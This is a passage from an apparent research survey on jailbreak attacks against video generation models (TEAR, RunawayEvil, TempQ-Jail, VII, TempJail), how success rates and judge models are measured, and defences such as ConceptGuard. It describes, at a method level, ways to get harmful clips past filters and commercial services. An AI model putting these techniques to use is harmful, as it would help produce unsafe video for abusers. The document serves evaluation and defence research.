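He and colleagues define a successful test as a prompt that looks safe and a clip that is unsafe, but their attack success rate also counts harmful clips from prompts that a text filter would flag. The table does not include the success rate under the stricter definition, but the pass rates set limits on it. On Hunyuan-Video, the three filters flagged 3.3%, 3.5% and 4.4% of TEAR's prompts. Even if no prompt was flagged twice and every flagged prompt produced a harmful clip, TEAR's strict success rate would still be 71%. FLIRT's could not be higher than 51%, because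 one filter alone flagged nearly half of its prompts. TEAR's lead therefore does not depend on the looser definition.

TEAR did worst on pornography, where it succeeded on 29 of 65 seeds (45%) on Hunyuan-Video and 27 of 65 (42%) on Wan 2.2, compared with 90% and 88% in the other five categories combined. Every competing attack also did worst on pornography, so the cause probably lies in the models or the judge. The two models' training data may have contained little explicit material.

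The lead of about 25 points is over methods that came from outside video-attack research or do not adapt to the target. The comparison omits *T2V-OptJail* and SceneSplit, two attacks built for video models.

Another test removed the seeds, so the attacker had to come up with its own requests. TEAR's success rate fell only slightly, to 79.2% on Hunyuan-Video and 76.9% on Wan 2.2, while FLIRT reached 55.1% and 53.8%. Testing without seeds is useful for developers who want to find unknown problems, but it is easier in one respect, because the clip doesn't have to match a particular request.

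#### How much the trained generator does

After the attacker writes a prompt, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL revises it based on the clip and the judges' comments. He et al. measured success with and without this refinement across their target models.

| | No refinement | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 57% to 71% | 83% to 95% |
| Prompts passing the filter for sexual and other unsuitable content | 79% to 86% | Above 95% |

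The results in the first column come from the trained generator. At the lower end, it did no better than FLIRT, which does not train a model. Before refinement, the filter flagged more of TEAR's prompts for unsuitable content than ART's, which passed at least 92% of the time. The high pass rates in the main comparison therefore depend heavily on refinement, which is consistent with the weak toxicity term in the reward.

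Most of the gain in success came in the first three rounds. If each round were an independent attempt with a 57% chance of success, three rounds would reach 92%. The actual increase was slower, presumably because the seeds left after each round are the hard ones. A fair test of the feedback would give the generator the same number of attempts without it. Lee and colleagues ran such a test for SceneSplit and found that feedback clearly helped.

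The same judges guide the refinement and determine the final score, so their errors have more chances to affect the result. GPT-4o labeled about 2.5% of the clips from ordinary prompts harmful. If every clip had that chance of a false alarm, a seed with nine clips would have a 20% chance of at least one. False alarms change the result only for seeds that would otherwise fail, so they could add a few percentage points to the success rate after eight rounds. They could add more if clips on violent subjects cause more false alarms than ordinary clips.

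PPO's contribution is harder to isolate because the paper's main results do not include the generator before PPO. The 57% to 71% figures are for a generator trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation in Reason2Attack and AUTEUR, so a gain in TEAR is plausible, but its size is unknown. Most of the generator's skill could come from imitating successful prompts.

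#### Variety and picture quality

Within each category, He and colleagues found considerable variety among the prompts. On a scale where 0 means identical prompts, the scores were 0.71 to 0.76 for wording and 0.69 to 0.73 for meaning. Repetition would be expected, as in the work of Perez and colleagues on chatbots, because the pattern term pulls every prompt towards the same average and the reward has no diversity term. The 65 seeds in each category supply some of this variety, and the KL penalty and the later revisions may preserve it. Without scores for the seeds themselves, it isn't possible to tell whether training increased or reduced the variety.

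Success also depended on the quality of the target's clips. Success rose with the number of denoising steps up to about 50 and was highest when the model was set to follow the prompt moderately strictly. He and colleagues suggest that clearer clips are easier for the judge to assess and for Qwen3-VL to improve on. A model that produces poor clips can therefore look safer than it is.

#### Commercial services and transfer

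He and colleagues also attacked three commercial services, Google's Veo 3.1, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2. The services accepted nearly 98% of the prompts, and the success rate was 85% or higher for most categories. It was lowest for pornography, at less than 80%. It was also slightly lower on Ray 2, which He and colleagues suspect follows prompts less closely.

TEAR was compared with other attacks only on the open models, so its figures for commercial services lack a baseline. Peng and colleagues found that unaltered prompts from T2VSafetyBench succeeded on Veo 3.1 more than a third of the time. They used a different judge and mix of categories, but their result suggests that a good part of TEAR's success on commercial services did not require a trained attacker.

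To test transfer, He and colleagues tried the prompts developed against each of the five models on the other four. For each set of prompts, the table shows the average success rate across those four models, calculated from the team's 20 results.

| Model | Prompts developed on this model, sent to the others | Prompts from the others, sent to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Hunyuan-Video | 76.5% | 76.9% |
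| Veo 3.1 | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Ray 2 | 77.0% | 72.8% |

The average is 76.4%, with individual results ranging from 68.5% to 82.6%. Prompts from the open models worked on Veo 3.1 about 81% of the time, so an attacker could do the expensive training on an open model and send only finished prompts to a paid service.

The main paper does not specify whether the transferred prompts included those that had failed on their original model. If He and colleagues reused only the successful ones, the share of all seeds that transferred would be lower. For prompts from Hunyuan-Video, it would be 82.3% of 76.5%, or about 63%.

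He and colleagues conclude that the five models share a weakness in handling time. The transfer results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a shared weakness to any indirect description. Sending the same events in a scrambled order, or in a prompt that describes them all at once, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### RunawayEvil: choosing a strategy for each image

Most attacks on generators start with a forbidden request and try to get it past the filters. RunawayEvil can instead start with a harmless picture and caption, and it changes both to try to make the target generate an unsafe clip. Its main tests use pictures and captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs. Any unsafe clip counts as a success, whether or not it matches a particular request.

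Each attack goes through these steps:

- the policy looks at the image and picks a strategy, a general idea for making the clip harmful;
- a vision-language model, called the planner, turns the strategy into a text for the video model and an instruction for editing the image;
- an image editor changes the picture, and the target makes a clip from the new picture and text;
- a judge model decides whether the clip is unsafe.

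If the clip is safe, the planner uses the feedback to revise the text and edit the image again. If it is unsafe, the system stores the successful attempt in a memory that the planner can use for similar images.

In RunawayEvil, reinforcement learning trains only the choice of strategy from a list. New strategies come from a language model, which regularly analyzes the stored successes during training and adds to the list. RL-JACK and CRACK also use a policy that picks from a list, but their lists are fixed.

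#### The reward

For each round, the reward is

*R* = success · bonus − step cost − λ₁ · (flagged(text) + flagged(edit)) − λ₂ · change(image)

Success is 1 if the judge finds the clip unsafe and 0 otherwise. The step cost is a small penalty for each round, which encourages quick attacks. The flagged terms measure how much the text and the editing instruction overlap with a list of harmful keywords. The change term is the perceptual distance between the edited picture and the original, measured with LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than a pixel comparison does.

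The two penalties for conspicuousness are only loosely related to what a filter would catch. The editing instruction goes to the attacker's own image editor and never reaches the target, so harmful words in it cannot trigger the target's text filter. An image filter has no access to the original photograph, so it cannot measure how much the image has changed. A large but innocent change, such as a new background, is penalized more than a small edit that adds something forbidden, although only the small edit is something the filter would be meant to catch. The reward also has no term for being blocked by the target, and all four targets were open models.

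(The paper's summary calls two of them, Open-Sora 2.0 and CogVideoX, commercial models, but its description of the experiments lists all four as open-source.)

#### The claimed margin

Wang and colleagues trained the policy on 5,000 COCO images and tested the attack on 200 others. They used three judge models, giving 12 combinations of target and judge. They compared RunawayEvil with adapted versions of the image-generator attacks SneakyPrompt, PGJ and DACA. They also tested on MM-SafetyBench, whose requests are harmful from the start. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations.

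| Attack | COCO | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| RunawayEvil | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| PGJ | 36.8% | 83.7% |
| DACA | 27.1% | 82.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 21.8% | 83.0% |

Wang and colleagues state that RunawayEvil outperforms existing methods by 58.5% to 79% on COCO, but its average lead is 50.8 percentage points over PGJ, the best competitor, and 65.8 over SneakyPrompt, the weakest. The ends of the claimed range match individual results, not averages. With the Gemma judge, RunawayEvil scored 89.5% and PGJ 31.0% on CogVideoX, a difference of 58.5 points, while on DynamiCrafter RunawayEvil scored 85.5% and SneakyPrompt 6.5%, a difference of 79 points. Across all 12 combinations, the lead over the best competitor ranges from 38.5 to 68.5 points.

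The lead shrinks to 9 points on MM-SafetyBench, probably because the two tests use different inputs. SneakyPrompt and PGJ disguise a forbidden request and try to keep its meaning. A COCO caption about people playing tennis contains nothing to disguise, so an attack that preserves its meaning should produce a harmless clip. RunawayEvil's planner, however, may add harmful content to any scene. The COCO test therefore largely measures whether an attack can introduce harm, which the older methods were not built to do.

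The three older attacks use different methods but score within a point of one another on MM-SafetyBench, which suggests that most of the requests would have produced harmful clips on these open models with little or no disguise. Results for the original requests would show whether this is true, but the main comparison does not include them.

#### What reinforcement learning added

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested the rest on two targets. The figures below are averages over the three judges.

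| Version | Wan 2.2 | DynamiCrafter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62.0% | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| With memory | 69.7% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| With memory and random choice of strategy | 71.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% |
| With memory and learned choice of strategy | 71.0% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| With learned choice and new strategies, no memory | 83.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 86.3% | 88.0% | 87.2% |

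Comparing random with learned choice isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, a difference of 2.7 points that comes entirely from DynamiCrafter. On Wan 2.2, random and learned choice have the same success rate with each of the three judges (75%, 68% and 70%). With 200 test images, the 5-point gain on DynamiCrafter could be partly chance. Even for the full system on Wan 2.2 with the Gemma judge, the paper reports 93% in one table and 91% in another.

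Adding new strategies had a much larger effect, raising the average from 74.2% to 87.2%. Reinforcement learning may still contribute more than 2.7 points in the full system, because a longer list can contain more strategies that are wrong for a given image, which would make choosing well more important. Measuring that contribution would require a test of random choice from the expanded list, which is missing. If random choice reached about 84%, the trained policy would add only about 3 points, but if the extra strategies didn't help without a trained policy and the rate stayed at 71.5%, the policy would add nearly 16.

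RL-JACK and CRACK provide better evidence that learning which strategy to choose can help, because both did much worse without the trained policy. RunawayEvil's planner already succeeded on about 60% of images without a strategy list, so almost any strategy could work on most images, which would leave a policy little to learn.

Training also uses at least 5,000 clips for one pass over the 5,000 training images. At a gain of 2.7 points, the learned choice would produce about 135 more successes over another 5,000 images. The same clips also filled the memory and led to the new strategies, so generating them is easier to justify for the system as a whole than for its policy alone.

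#### Which parts of the reward mattered

Wang and colleagues trained the full system with simpler rewards as well. The averages cover the same two targets and three judges.

| Reward | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Success only | 82.0% |
| Success and step cost | 84.2% |
| Success, step cost and flagged words | 85.5% |
| Success, step cost, flagged words and image change | 87.2% |

When RunawayEvil was rewarded only for success, it scored within about 5 points of the version trained with the full reward. Many of its attempts succeeded before the policy had learned anything, so sparse rewards were hardly a problem, unlike in MM-Plan's attack on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

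Adding penalties for flagged words and image changes raised the success rate. This is surprising because the penalties train the policy to trade some success for less conspicuous inputs, so a perfectly trained policy could never succeed more often with them than without them. They may have helped by giving the policy some feedback on failed attempts, or because conspicuous edits tend to spoil the clip. The gains could also be due to chance, since each was only 1 to 2 points and one of the six underlying results fell when the image penalty was added.

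A stronger penalty on flagged words steadily reduced their use and slightly lowered the success rate, while a stronger penalty on image changes made the edits harder to see and moderately raised the success rate.

#### Text, image and feedback

When the planner could change only the text, the average success rate was 51.2%, and when it could change only the image, the rate was 47.8%. The rate rose to 79.7% when the planner changed both without coordinating them, and to 87.2% when it coordinated the changes.

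With two independent chances of 51.2% and 47.8%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.488 · 0.522, or about 75%. Most of the benefit of using both inputs could therefore come from having two ways to make the clip harmful. Peng and colleagues credit RunawayEvil's success to its use of the interaction between text and image, and the 7.5-point gain from coordination is the most direct evidence for this.

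Feedback during the attack made a larger difference than coordination. A single attempt succeeded 46.2% of the time, and ten steps planned without feedback succeeded 67.3% of the time. When the planner could respond to each failed clip, the rate was 87.2%. As with TEAR, much of the final success rate comes from a general-purpose model revising its work after failures, without any training.

The policy was useful on images it had not seen in training, but the main tests do not show whether it transfers between targets, because they never apply a policy trained against one video model to another. TEAR has better evidence of transfer, although it tested finished prompts on other models and did not test how well its prompt generator would do against a new one.

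### Video attacks in 2026

As of early October 2026, TEAR and RunawayEvil appear to be the only published attacks that use reinforcement learning against video generators. Later attacks rely on fixed procedures, searches or supervised learning.

*VII* (February 2026) describes an attack on image-to-video models that needs no training. It moves the harmful intent from the text into the starting image as a visual instruction, which the model then follows. Hou and colleagues had found the same weakness in image-editing models. *VII*'s targets were four commercial services: Kling 2.5 Turbo, Veo 3.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro and PixVerse V5. The attack succeeded up to 83.5% of the time on PixVerse and 81.5% on Kling. For sexual content on PixVerse, it cut the refusal rate from over 80% to almost zero.

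These rates are close to RunawayEvil's 87.6%, and VII achieved them on services with working safeguards. The two attacks were tested with different requests and judges, so the rates can't be used to tell which attack is stronger. VII's results show that an attacker can get harmful clips from commercial image-to-video services without training a policy. RunawayEvil's main results don't include any such service.

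*TempJail* (August 2026) also attacks image-to-video models without a trained policy. It splits a harmful idea between the starting picture and a harmless description of movement. Its test of success is stricter than RunawayEvil's because the picture, text and finished clip must all pass the target's filters, and a language model and human reviewers must still judge the clip unsafe. RunawayEvil's policy needs only an unsafe clip to earn its bonus.

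#### Predicting which prompts will work

*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reinforcement learning. Its premise is that an attacker can write any number of prompts at almost no cost but can afford to send only a few to the target, because each clip is expensive to generate. The order in which the attacker tries the prompts therefore matters.

Their attack prepares 40 candidate prompts for each request. A small predictor then estimates how each one would do, and the attack sends them in order of the score

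*U* = P(pass) · (α · meaning + β · harm + γ · time) + μ · uncertainty

P(pass) is the predicted chance that the prompt gets through the text filter. Meaning is its similarity to the original request, while harm and time are predictions of how harmful the clip will be and how long the harm will persist. Multiplying by P(pass) keeps a prompt that the filter will probably block from ranking high because of its other qualities, which TEAR's sum of rewards allows. The uncertainty term comes from five copies of the predictor. When they disagree about a prompt, it moves up slightly, so that the attack does not overlook prompts the predictor cannot judge well.

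Fang and colleagues trained the predictor on 450 earlier attempts on other requests and then froze it, so it does not change in response to the target's answers. The method is therefore supervised learning with an exploration bonus. A reinforcement-learning attacker would also use its results to change which prompts it writes.

#### A test with a limited budget

Fang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the prompt passed the filter, the clip was harmful and kept the original intent, and the harmful event lasted more than a moment. The first three conditions correspond to the pass, harm and meaning terms of the general objective.

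The target was CogVideoX-5B behind a text filter based on GPT-4o mini. Each attack could make at most ten queries per request, including queries the filter blocked.

| | TempQ-Jail | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Success within five queries | 48.9% | 44.3% |
| Success within ten queries | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| Average number of queries | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The test had 70 requests, so the leads of 4 to 5 points amount to about three requests each. Fang and colleagues started with 90 requests and removed those for which at least one attack produced fewer than ten usable prompts, which may have excluded harder cases. The clips were also only about two seconds long, leaving little time for an event to develop.

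If the predictor lets an attack use half a query less per request on average, it would take about 900 requests to make up for the 450 attempts it learned from. A developer who already has records from earlier tests would not need to make new attempts to train it.

TempQ-Jail's comparison covers six earlier attacks, including T2V-OptJail and SceneSplit, but not TEAR. A test of TEAR's generator could use the same rules, counting every clip against the budget, including those used for refinement. Running this test before and after PPO would also measure what reinforcement learning contributes to the generator.

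## What the reported success rates measure

Three of the attacks on video generators have headline success rates of 82.3% (TEAR), 87.6% (RunawayEvil) and 65.4% (TempQ-Jail). These rates cannot be used to rank the attacks because each team chose its own judge, target, limit on attempts and competing methods. Any of these choices can change a success rate by more than the gap between two attacks.

### Judges disagree

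Wang and colleagues scored RunawayEvil and three older attacks with three judge models and reported each judge's results separately. These are the success rates for attacks on the video model CogVideoX that started from ordinary COCO photographs.

| Attack | Qwen-VL as judge | LLaVA-Next as judge | Gemma 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 26.0% | 30.5% | 10.0% |
| DACA | 16.5% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
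| PGJ | 41.5% | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| RunawayEvil | 85.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |

SneakyPrompt's success rate is three times as high when LLaVA-Next is the judge as when Gemma is. Its rate is higher than DACA's with Qwen-VL as the judge, but lower with the other two. RunawayEvil has the highest rate with every judge, but its lead over PGJ varies from 42 to 58.5 percentage points.

An attack that uses its judge's feedback may also produce different clips for each judge, so a better test has several judges score the same outputs. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) ran this kind of test on stored answers from models that read images. For one attack, four judges gave success rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack but lacked the harmful part. All four still agreed on which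 of two test conditions was safer.

In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five judges rated the same 6,840 attempts on text models. Four of them called between 58.3% and 66.5% of the attempts harmful, and the fifth called 20.0% harmful.

#### How errors change a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

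measured rate = *c* · *r* + *f* · (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags.

In *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), a GPT-4o judge rating answers from models that take video as input agreed with people on 88.2% of 1,132 answers. It missed 3.9% of the harmful answers and flagged 19.7% of the harmless ones as harmful. Those error rates would inflate a weak attack's score far more than a strong one's. An attack that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score 27%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 81%.

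If the judge had the same error rates on every attack, it would understate the gap between a strong attack and a weak one. But error rates can differ between targets. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful outputs from the first target and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

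#### Agreement with people

Many papers report that their judge agrees with people about 90% of the time. Agreement was 92.5% for generated images in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) and 91.7% for answers to image-based attacks in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026).

A judge's agreement with human labels depends on which outputs people check. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) checked its judge only on images that three annotators had labelled unanimously, which leaves out the cases a judge is most likely to get wrong. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) deliberately included many borderline answers and reported 80.0% agreement, although its main comparisons came out the same with human labels.

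*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers from text models, all of which a first judge had flagged as harmful. On a set with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so this result does not mean that judges guess on ordinary outputs. It does matter for reported success rates, because papers count flagged answers as successes.

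#### Harm in a clip

Video judges also need a rule for turning several frames into one verdict. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) shows GPT-4 one frame per second together with the original prompt, and reports that its scores correlate strongly with human ratings. This does not show that the success rate is right, because a judge that rates every clip too harshly can still correlate strongly with human ratings. The prompt may also influence the judge, despite an instruction to rate only the frames.

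*Two Frames Matter* (2026), which introduces an attack called TFM, checks a frame every half second and counts the whole clip as unsafe if any frame is. A five-second clip has about ten such frames. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames, independently of one another, it would flag about 18% of harmless clips of that length.

Judges can also miss harm. In *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro detected only 17.9% of videos in which the harm was spread over the clip, and 44.3% when given a list of harm types to look for. Reported success rates could therefore be too low for attacks that hide harm in a sequence of events.

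### Exploiting the judge

RunawayEvil keeps revising its text and image until the judge labels a clip unsafe, and that same verdict counts as the success. As with TEAR, retrying gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it flags a share *f* of harmless clips, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a target that never produces anything harmful still has a 40% chance of appearing to fail at least once in ten attempts. At the 19.7% false-alarm rate measured in Video-SafetyBench, that chance rises to 89%. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. In practice, a judge that correctly passes one version of a clip will often pass the next, so the figures are probably too high for simple retries.

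Reinforcement learning can make false alarms more common, because a false alarm earns the same reward as a real success and training reinforces the kind of output that caused it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt, with a version that uses REINFORCE to guide the search with a judge's scores. It reports how often another judge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one target, the figure was 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the REINFORCE version. We would expect this if the attack had learned to produce misleading answers, but the result covers only one judge and one target.

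False alarms can also inflate the success rates of attacks that only retry. In another comparison from the same paper, an attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), an attack on text models, states that the same judge guides the attacker and decides the final result. It estimates that the judge flags 12% of harmless conversations and misses 15% of harmful ones, and it gives the success rate an error margin of about 2.5 points. By the formula above, the error stays that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 10%, the measured rate would be 19%.

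The simplest precaution is a final judge that had no part in the attack. *TRAP* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to text jailbreaks, also compares each method's own judge with labels from three people who could not see the automated verdicts. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. Azulay and colleagues used three, who were unanimous 84.3% of the time, and gave an answer the lowest score when a disagreement could not be settled. But judges can make the same mistakes. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

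### Targets with and without filters

RunawayEvil's four targets were all open models, although Wang and colleagues call two of them commercial in the paper's summary. More importantly, they describe the attack's aim as bypassing the target's safety filter and producing an unsafe clip, but they count an attempt as successful if the judge labels the clip unsafe. For their main experiments, they list four video models and three judges, but no deployed filter.

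The 87.6% success rate is therefore evidence that the attack can steer these models towards unsafe clips, but not that it can get past a filter. The paper's claim that the attack breaks the models' security mechanisms goes beyond what the main experiments tested.

Researchers can make an open model a more realistic target by adding a filter. Fang and colleagues put a text filter in front of CogVideoX-5B to test TempQ-Jail, and *T2V-OptJail* counts a success only if the prompt passes the filter and the clip is unsafe. The success rates then apply to the particular filter used. Fang and colleagues' filter was meant to stop prompts that describe unsafe content directly, and they did not filter the finished clips. A commercial service that checks both prompts and clips could be much harder to attack.

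A prompt can also pass a filter without producing the intended harm. In Fang and colleagues' test, the filter blocked none of TFM's prompts, so TFM's success rate would have been 100% if success meant only passing the filter. But 84.0% of the prompts led to a clip without the intended harm, and only 2.2% met every condition for success.

A result against one filter may not hold for another of the same type. This may partly explain why SneakyPrompt did much worse against a keyword filter in the 2025 re-test than in 2023.

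### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a request has a 30% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once 83% of the time with five attempts and 97% of the time with ten, even though the attack does not improve from one attempt to the next.

A 30% success rate can also mean that 30% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case more attempts don't raise it. Most real attacks fall somewhere between this case and independent attempts. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* that SneakyPrompt succeeded 20% of the time with one image per prompt and 38% with four. Independent attempts would have given 59% with four. One paper's success rate therefore can't be converted to another's number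 of attempts by formula alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an extreme case in earlier work on text models. One attack had a reported success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first attack's result was selected from 392 answers per request, while the second attack produced only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

#### What a video query costs

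The number of attempts matters more for video because each one may require generating a new clip. TempQ-Jail therefore ranks its prompts before sending any to the target. Fang and colleagues count blocked prompts as queries too, and stop at the first success.

By the TempQ-Jail paper's strictest definition of success, 11.0% of the attack's queries succeeded. The 65.4% success rate comes from the same experiment and is the share of requests that succeeded at least once within ten queries. An operator can use the 11.0% figure to estimate how many harmful clips get through and the 65.4% figure to judge whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

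The ranking of attacks can change with the query limit and the definition of success. In the table, basic success means the prompt passed the filter and produced the intended harm. Strict success also requires the harm to last more than a moment.

| Attack | Basic, 5 queries | Basic, 10 queries | Strict, 5 queries | Strict, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 63.7% | 79.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
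| T2V-OptJail | 57.1% | 77.1% | 44.3% | 57.1% |
| DACA | 55.4% | 72.9% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| SceneSplit | 18.3% | 35.7% | 12.9% | 24.3% |

T2V-OptJail does better than DACA in the first three columns and worse in the last. Its lead in the third column is equivalent to less than one request out of the 70.

A test that gives every attack the same number of queries can still disadvantage some of them. SceneSplit did far better on commercial services in its own paper, with up to 15 attempts and feedback after each, than in Fang and colleagues' test. Fang and colleagues fixed the order of all prompts in advance, which removes that feedback, and their two-second clips leave little time for a series of scenes. Their results show how well SceneSplit's prompts work as a fixed list, not how well the full attack works.

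### Baselines and hand-written attacks

A 90% success rate is weak evidence that an attack works if the unaltered requests succeed 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues' comparison on MM-SafetyBench does not include the unaltered requests. The older attacks in it score between 78% and 87%, depending on the target and judge, and RunawayEvil scores between 88% and 96%.

The requests may partly explain these high scores. MM-SafetyBench is meant for models that answer in text, and its categories include legal and financial advice. It is hard to say what an unsafe video about financial advice would show. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful text requests. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for seven.

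They also tested simple repetition. They sent these 160 requests undisguised to Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 answers to each with a setting that makes answers more varied, and counted a request as successful if any of its answers was. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with about as many attempts but a different judge. A trained attacker should therefore have to beat repeated sampling of the unaltered request with the same number of attempts, as well as the single unaltered attempt that papers often use as a baseline.

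#### Is training needed?

Mustafa and colleagues tested whether people need an automated attack. They wrote prompts by hand using five general strategies, without optimisation or access to the model, and compared them with published attacks on Stable Diffusion. The table gives the range of success rates across three image filters.

| Attack | One image per prompt | Four images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
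| SneakyPrompt | 17% to 25% | 34% to 45% |
| Best hand-written strategy | 44% to 59% | 67% to 74% |
| MMA | 55% to 61% | 76% to 79% |
| PLA | 64% to 70% | 84% to 90% |

With four images, all five hand-written strategies beat SneakyPrompt against every filter. None beat MMA or PLA, which use optimisation without reinforcement learning. On four commercial systems (Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen), the best hand-written strategy succeeded in 69% to 74% of 150 attempts per system.

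These results are a strong argument against using SneakyPrompt as the baseline for new attacks. They don't show whether training is worthwhile, because the comparison included no other reinforcement-learning attack and left out attackers trained on many requests, such as Reason2Attack and GenBreak.

The hand-written prompts may also have been tested on an easier task. On the commercial systems, Mustafa and colleagues used prompts that suited each strategy and did not measure whether the pictures matched a particular forbidden request. A disguise that makes the picture milder will pass more filters. The researchers identified successes using existing safety checkers and their own inspection, and they acknowledge that other people may judge the pictures differently.

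### What a credible result should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success precisely before comparing rates and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack. For attacks on models that read or make media, a credible result should include:

- the exact test of success, including whether the output must match the original request and how long harm must last in a video;
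- the judge's false alarms and misses, measured against people who cannot see its verdicts;
- a final score from a judge that did not reward or guide the attacker;
- the target's version, the test date, every known filter and the share of attempts blocked;
- success after one attempt and after several fixed numbers of attempts, with blocked queries, retries and training queries all counted;
- results for unaltered requests, repeated sampling, hand-written prompts and an untrained version of the attacker, each with the same number of attempts;
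- the number of requests and the variation between repeated training runs.

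## Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tested defences that check the request before the model receives it, intervene while the model generates a clip, or change the model itself through training. In many published tests, the defence cuts harmful outputs by more than half. Most of these tests use prompts written without knowledge of the defence, so they are weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker that trains against it.

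### Old prompts and trained attackers

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a reinforcement-learning attacker that trains against a defence becomes more likely to produce attempts that get past it.

Suppose an attacker knows ten ways to disguise a request, and each works 60% of the time on an undefended model. A new defence blocks nine of them. Old prompts that use all ten disguises equally now succeed 6% of the time, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But an attacker that trains against the defended model can learn to use only the tenth disguise, which brings its success rate back to 60%.

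Testing a new target with old prompts measures how well an attack policy made for the old target works on the new one. The new target's resistance depends on the best policy an attacker can learn against it. That policy does at least as well as the old one, so the test gives only a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve.

Tests with old prompts have some value because the few that still work also give a new attacker a starting point. With a pass-or-fail reward and groups of eight attempts, GRPO gets a signal from about 39% of its groups when 6% of attempts succeed, but from fewer than 1% when one in a thousand does.

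The filter-aware version of RedDiffuser got almost all its pictures past two image filters, compared with about half for the ordinary version.

### ConceptGuard: checking image and text together

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for video models that take a starting image and a text prompt. CLIP, an existing encoder, turns both into embeddings. A small trained network adjusts each embedding using the other, sets the weight of each, and combines them. It then scores the result against 200 unsafe concepts.

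If the highest score exceeds a threshold, a second stage changes the request. The 15 best-matching concepts define a set of unsafe directions in the space of embeddings. ConceptGuard looks for words in the prompt that lie mostly along those directions and removes that part of their embeddings:

safe embedding = *t* − *P*(*t*)

Here *t* is the embedding of a word or word fragment, and *P*(*t*) is the part of *t* along the unsafe directions. If the only unsafe direction were the first coordinate, an embedding of (3, 1) would become (0, 1). ConceptGuard makes this change only in the early denoising steps. An image editor also alters the starting picture to remove the concept with the highest score.

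Ma and colleagues tested the whole system on CogVideoX with 100 unsafe requests, 25 in each of four categories. They used a vision-language model to judge the clips.

| Defence | Harmful clips |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| SAFREE, which changes only the text | 80% |
| Concepts picked at random from one category | 60% to 68% |
| ConceptGuard, image editing only | 62% |
| ConceptGuard, full system | 10% |

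The drop from 90% to 10% is large, but the results with random concepts make it harder to explain. For violent requests, removing sexual concepts lowered the share of harmful clips from 96% to 48%, while removing violent concepts lowered it only to 80%. Some of the protection may therefore come from disrupting the request in general. If so, harmless requests that ConceptGuard flags by mistake could also be disrupted, and the main results do not measure the effect on those clips.

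The detection results give a rough limit on such mistakes. On pairs with an unsafe image and a safe text, a checker that read only the text scored exactly 50%, so about half of those pairs were probably harmless. ConceptGuard classified 94.4% of the pairs correctly. Its false-alarm rate there could be anywhere from zero, if all its errors were misses, to about 11%, if all were false alarms.

Every unsafe image-text pair in the tests included at least one input that was unsafe on its own, so the tests leave out the hardest case, in which a harmless image and harmless text together produce a harmful clip.

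ConceptGuard also detected about 99% of requests whose text came from MMA. This is an easy test, because MMA's prompts keep the embedding of the forbidden request, which is what ConceptGuard measures. Ma and colleagues did not test a reinforcement-learning attacker, which would look for requests whose embeddings seem harmless but that produce harmful clips.

### TrajShield: predicting how a scene will unfold

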